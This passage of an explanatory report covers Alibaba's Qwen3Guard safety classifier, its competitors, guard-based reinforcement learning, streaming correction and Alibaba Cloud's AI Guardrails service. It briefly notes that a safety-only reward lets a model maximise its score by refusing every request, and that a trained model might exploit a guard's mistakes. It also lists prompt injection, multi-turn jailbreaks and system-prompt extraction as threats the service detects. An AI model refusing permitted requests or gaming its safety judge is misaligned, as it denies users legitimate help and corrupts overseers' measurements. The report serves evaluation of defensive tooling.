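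There are also reasons not to treat 33.8% as a general measure of Qwen3Guard. Young's study used new prompts, written for the study in styles that Young expected to succeed. Some labels are open to dispute. For example, one prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want a chatbot to answer. The result also depends on how the test counted Controversial verdicts, which are most likely on prompts like these. The study's breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, although the accuracy figures fit the lower total. The study is still good evidence that scores on public test sets overstate how well Qwen3Guard will handle unfamiliar prompts.

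### Newer competitors

Several guards released since Qwen3Guard let the operator write the policy, and some of them also read images:

| Guard | Developer | Size | Reads | Operator can supply a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Text | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | Text and images | No |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | 20B | Text | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3B | Text and images | Yes |
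| SingGuard | Ant Group | 4B, 8B | Text and images | Yes |

Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral*, an operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns them into a score. The operator can set a threshold on this score, which gives finer control than Qwen3Guard's two modes.

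Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with other guards on RTP-LX and PolyGuard's test data. They have an interest in the result, and they averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose scores. Some of their F1 scores are:

| Language and task | Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 85.6 | 56.9 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Chinese prompts | 76.2 | 44.6 | 87.5 | 83.5 |
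| Arabic prompts | 74.6 | 51.5 | 85.6 | 77.9 |
| English responses | 87.7 | 65.8 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Chinese responses | 82.3 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Arabic responses | 87.6 | 56.5 | 88.5 | 87.1 |

Qwen3Guard is at least 20 points ahead of Llama Guard 4 on both prompts and responses for every language in the full results. This strongly supports the Qwen team's main claim, since Mistral had no reason to favour Alibaba. Qwen3Guard is about level with PolyGuard and Shieldstral on responses and behind them on prompts.

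Averaging the modes makes Qwen3Guard look worse on prompts than it would in strict mode, because its loose-mode scores on RTP-LX are so low. The Qwen team's method has the opposite bias, and neither figure is what an operator would get from one fixed setting. PolyGuard's scores are also somewhat suspect, because its training and test data both derive from WildGuard's. This may help explain why it scores 88.5 on Arabic responses here but caught only 41 of 610 unsafe ones in *SalamahBench*.

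Shieldstral's advantage is clearer when the policy changes. Calvi and colleagues tested whether guards could distinguish similar harms, for example by flagging physical violence but not kidnapping. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is slower because it writes out its reasoning first, reached 94.1. Qwen3Guard scored far lower, with 62.6 on the broad category of physical harm. It wasn't built for this task. It flags the kidnapping text because kidnapping is harmful, and the test counts that as a mistake. The score matters only to an operator that wants to block one kind of harm and allow another.

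SingGuard comes from Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model. The operator's rules replace its default policy. SingGuard can answer immediately or check the text against each rule in turn, which takes longer but leaves a record for auditors. *SingGuard* (2026), Ant's paper on the model, reports that it had the highest average F1 in all six groups of test sets, four of which were text-only.

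SingGuard's results on changing rules are more modest. Its slow mode reached 74% accuracy, up from 65% for Qwen3-VL without the extra training. As with YuFeng-XGuard, a badly written policy can also cause errors. SingGuard may label a harmful text safe if none of the operator's rules covers it.

SingGuard's default political category is also broader than Qwen3Guard's. inclusionAI's model card, *SingGuard*, lists political advocacy, unrest and attacks on political figures alongside rumours and historical distortion. Several of these can include truthful speech. However, an operator can remove the category from SingGuard's policy before the model processes any text, whereas an operator using Qwen3Guard has to ignore the political label after the model produces it.

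## How does Alibaba use its guard models, and what does Alibaba Cloud sell?

In experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train the model and to correct its responses as it wrote them. Alibaba Cloud also uses Qwen3Guard in the checks it sells to companies that build applications on Qwen and other models.

### Training Qwen3-4B-SafeRL

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that the team trained further with reinforcement learning. During training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a rule gives each one a reward, and responses with higher rewards become more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two reward rules, both based on verdicts from the 4B Gen model.

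The safety-only rule gives a response 1 point if Qwen3Guard labels both the thinking content and the final answer Safe, and 0 otherwise. A Controversial label counts as unsafe, as in strict mode. A model can get the maximum score under this rule by refusing every request.

The hybrid rule adds a score for helpfulness from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

| Qwen3Guard's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
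| The thinking content or the answer is unsafe | The helpfulness score, but never above −10 |
| The answer is a refusal | The helpfulness score, but never above −5 |
| Neither | The helpfulness score |

For example, a response with a helpfulness score of 3 gets a final score of 3 if it is safe and not a refusal, −5 if it is a refusal and −10 if it is unsafe. Being helpful therefore can't offset the penalty for an unsafe response. The technical report doesn't make clear whether Controversial responses count as unsafe under this rule.

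The training prompts were all harmful and came from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes both direct requests and requests disguised, for instance, as fiction. The team had Qwen3-4B answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because identical verdicts from the guard would give the model nothing to learn from. This left about 13,700 samples with thinking and 6,700 without.

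The hybrid rule penalises refusals even when the request is harmful, so the model learns to give a harmless answer instead. In the team's example, a user asks how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model describes a tampered staircase and a cover-up, while SafeRL advises on the character's motives and the consequences of the crime.

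The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. It didn't use Qwen3Guard as the judge, because the trained model might have learned to exploit the guard's mistakes. WildGuard and a large Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, judged safety separately, and WildGuard also counted refusals. All figures are percentages:

| | Original Qwen3-4B | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
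| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |

Most of the test prompts are harmful, so a high refusal rate isn't bad in itself. But if the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the safety-only model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. The hybrid model avoids this. It refuses less often than the original model and gives safe answers far more often.

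The hybrid model's measured safety depends on the judge. When the model responds without thinking, WildGuard labels 1.9% of its responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B labels 13.5% unsafe. The team's summary uses only WildGuard's figures for the improvement in safety. Neither judge is a neutral standard, because WildGuard makes many mistakes on public test sets and a version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Human labels on a sample of the responses would have helped settle the disagreement. By both judges' ratings, though, the hybrid training made the model much safer.

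The team also says that the model "retains high general capability". This is roughly true with thinking turned off, where scores on mathematics, coding and science tests moved by about a point. With thinking turned on, the score fell from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, from 65.6 to 63.5 on mathematics, and from 48.4 to 47.5 on coding. The team gives no margins of error, so some of this may be chance, but the GPQA drop is large enough that the summary should mention it. On Arena-Hard, where another AI model compares answers to general requests, the score rose from 13.7 to 16.6.

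### Correcting a response as the chatbot writes it

In its other experiment, the team left Qwen3-4B unchanged and used the 4B Stream model to catch harmful text as Qwen3-4B generated it. The surrounding software followed a published method called CARE, which holds the chatbot's latest text in a 40-token buffer before showing it to the user. If the guard detects harmful text, the software goes back to an earlier point, prompts the chatbot to reflect on the problem and has it continue from there. It can retry up to five times.

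The buffer gives the guard time to react before the user sees the text. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured typical delays of well under 40 tokens, so the buffer should hide most of the harmful text.

| | Without thinking: alone | Without thinking: with CARE | With thinking: alone | With thinking: with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 95.7% | 59.0% | 88.9% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 72.0% |
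| Quality score | 50.0 | 66.4 | 58.1 | 67.8 |
| Average extra wait, in tokens | – | 70.1 | – | 101.0 |

Qwen3-235B rates CARE almost as safe as SafeRL when the chatbot answers without thinking, but 11 points lower when it thinks first. This gap fits the guard's slower detection of harm in thinking content. The extra wait is about as long as the chatbot would take to write 70 or 100 more tokens, which is noticeable but tolerable in most conversations.

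The rise in quality is harder to interpret because Qwen3-235B scored both quality and safety, and may have given the corrected responses higher quality scores simply because they were safer. The team argues that CARE preserves normal performance because it steps in only when the guard raises an alarm. But the results include no separate figure for harmless prompts, so they don't show how often false alarms make the chatbot rewrite good answers.

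### One request through Model Studio

Developers use Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio platform to access AI models over the internet. To add AI Guardrails, a customer activates the service, authorises it in the Model Studio console and includes a short instruction in each request to turn on the input and output checks. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, the customer's software sends the prompt "Give me a plan to rob a bank" to the model Qwen-Plus.

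The input check examines the prompt. If the prompt passes, Qwen-Plus writes a response, which the output check examines. If either check fails, the customer's software receives an error instead of the response. In the example, the error message is "Output data may contain inappropriate content", which suggests that the output check blocked the response. The error doesn't include a harm category, but the customer can look up the moderation results in the console.

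Model Studio selects the checks according to the chat model. Alibaba Cloud describes four of them as based on Qwen3Guard:

| Service | What it checks | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| qwen_query_check_pro | Prompts | Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max series |
| qwen_response_check_pro | Responses | Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max series |
| qwen_query_check | Prompts | All other series |
| qwen_response_check | Responses | All other series |

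For each check that uses Qwen3Guard, Alibaba Cloud also offers an alternative that it doesn't describe as based on Qwen3Guard, but it recommends the Qwen3Guard version. The two "pro" services sometimes also use a moderation language model to improve accuracy. Separate services check images. The service list doesn't specify which size of Qwen3Guard the checks use, or whether they use the Gen or Stream version.

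The labels cover much more than the open model's harm categories. They include gambling, advertising, superstition, vulgar slang and meaningless text, and one each for content related to Buddhism, Taoism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism. Other labels mark suspected "political figures" and "political entities". Unlike Qwen3Guard's political category, these two aren't limited to deliberate falsehoods, so a true statement about a politician could trigger one.

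Customers can turn off most tags, but not the ones Alibaba Cloud calls "red-line" tags, which the Model Studio instructions don't list. A company that wants its chatbot to discuss politics or religion should check in the console which tags it can disable before relying on the service.

### What else AI Guardrails detects

Customers can also use AI Guardrails outside Model Studio, including with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They can call it directly from their own software or connect it through a network gateway. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Benefits* page, the service combines Qwen3Guard with another moderation model based on Qwen. Besides harmful text, it looks for:

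- **Personal and company data**, such as credit card numbers, which it grades by sensitivity.
- **Prompt injection**, in which someone hides instructions in a prompt or document to make an AI system ignore its original ones. This includes jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation.
- **Malicious files**, such as PDF or Word documents with hidden scripts or viruses.
- **Malicious links**, such as phishing sites, in text that the AI system receives or writes.
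- **Hallucination**, meaning false or unsupported statements by the AI system. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Guardrails product overview* describes this as checking the output against reference sources.
- **Attempts to extract the system prompt**, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot.

A company that can run Qwen3Guard itself without a licence fee might still pay for AI Guardrails to get these additions. Qwen3Guard can recognise an explicit jailbreak or leaked personal details, but it can't scan a document for viruses or compare an answer with a company's records.

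Alibaba Cloud says the service accurately recognises disguised wording, such as homophones and metaphors, but gives no precision, recall or error rates on its product pages. On its help page, it warns only that image moderation can make mistakes and that it can't guarantee "100% accuracy". Qwen3Guard's benchmark scores are a poor substitute because the service adds another model, word lists and adjustable thresholds, so customers will have to measure the service's errors on their own text.

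### Settings, limits and prices

AI Guardrails gives customers more control than the open model's strict and loose modes. Many of its labels have a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Alibaba Cloud's *What is AI Guardrails* says customers can set each label's threshold in one-point steps. They can also add words to block, such as competitors' names. Alibaba Cloud's *Features* page also describes lists of words to ignore and a library of prepared answers to show in place of blocked text. Customers can create a detection agent with its own labels and instructions for needs specific to their business.

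For direct calls, the service converts the scores into a risk level. Alibaba Cloud's *API integration guide*, updated in January 2026, advises customers to act on high-risk text, have a person review medium-risk text, and treat low-risk text as harmless unless they need to catch as much as possible. Unlike Qwen3Guard's Controversial label, the medium level depends on thresholds that customers can adjust.

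Alibaba Cloud offers separate text checks for China and for international use. The international guide lists servers in Singapore and a limit of 2,000 characters per check, roughly 350 English words. Customers have to split a longer response into several checks, and a harmful passage that runs across a split may be harder to recognise. Each account can make up to 50 requests a second.

Alibaba Cloud gives conflicting information about speed. It promises results in less than a second in its product overview, but says on its help page that immediate checks "generally take seconds" and advises customers to run their own tests. Checks that return their results later take about 30 seconds. Customers who need moderation for live chat have good reason to test the service before committing to it, because a delay of several seconds before each answer would be a serious drawback.

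Alibaba Cloud charges for AI Guardrails by usage, but neither the product overview nor the Model Studio instructions give a unit price. In Model Studio, it charges by the token, with a minimum of 1,000 tokens per check. If a user asks a 20-token question and gets a 300-token answer, the customer pays for two 1,000-token checks, more than six times the actual text. This minimum makes the service relatively expensive for chatbots with short exchanges.

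### Moderating what people post

Alibaba Cloud also sells Content Moderation, which checks text, pictures, video and audio that people upload to social networks, shops and games. It checks for problems that matter less in a chatbot, such as spam, fake reviews, counterfeit goods and offensive usernames. Alibaba Cloud uses the name AI Guardrails both for a separate service and for the product family that contains that service and Content Moderation.

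The choice between Content Moderation and Guardrails depends on the application's main purpose. Alibaba Cloud recommends Content Moderation for a social network whose users upload AI-generated pictures, and Guardrails for an AI companion that chats with its users. The two overlap somewhat, since Alibaba Cloud's *Use LLM moderation* includes a service for AI-generated text among the moderation tools. Those tools use Qwen models adapted for moderation, which Alibaba Cloud doesn't describe as versions of Qwen3Guard.

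Content Moderation's published prices start at 7.5 yuan for 10,000 pieces of text and 15 yuan for 10,000 images, for each type of check. These prices aren't a reliable guide to the cost of AI Guardrails, because Alibaba Cloud charges by the item for Content Moderation and by the token for the Model Studio checks.

### The Chinese rules behind the services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They prohibit generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, along with false and harmful information that other laws ban. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and distributing it, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model,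 and report the matter to the authorities.

AI Guardrails can help a company find and block such content, but the company still has to correct its model and report illegal content itself. These rules probably account for many of the product's political labels. A label for a political figure covers much more than the law prohibits, so a company that blocks everything under it will remove a lot of lawful text.

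The Measures for Labeling Artificial Intelligence-Generated Synthetic Content took effect in September 2025. They require a noticeable label on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with details such as the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

AI Guardrails can add visible or invisible watermarks to generated images, and Alibaba Cloud cites the labelling measures as the reason. A visible watermark can help a company meet the requirement for a noticeable label. An invisible one isn't enough by itself, because the measures require the metadata label and only encourage digital watermarks. According to the product overview, the service can also watermark text, but the more detailed descriptions mention only images.

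### Qwen4-Max and models without a guard

The safeguards Alibaba announced for Qwen4-Max in November 2026 change the chatbot itself, whereas a guard model is a separate model that checks the chatbot's text. According to Stan, Alibaba removed training data that would have made the model better at carrying out cyberattacks, but kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures cover dangers that Qwen3Guard's categories barely distinguish, and they don't depend on a guard model recognising a harmful request. Alibaba doesn't appear to have named a guard model among the safeguards, but it could still use one because Qwen4-Max has closed weights and runs on Alibaba's servers. The "pro" checks in Model Studio also cover the Qwen-Max series, so they probably apply to Qwen4-Max when a customer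 turns them on.

Alibaba has no such control over models that people download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the previous flagship, are downloadable. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) says that Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly. Downloaded models keep their safety training, although further training can weaken it. Qwen3Guard is a separate download, and anyone can run a Qwen model without it.
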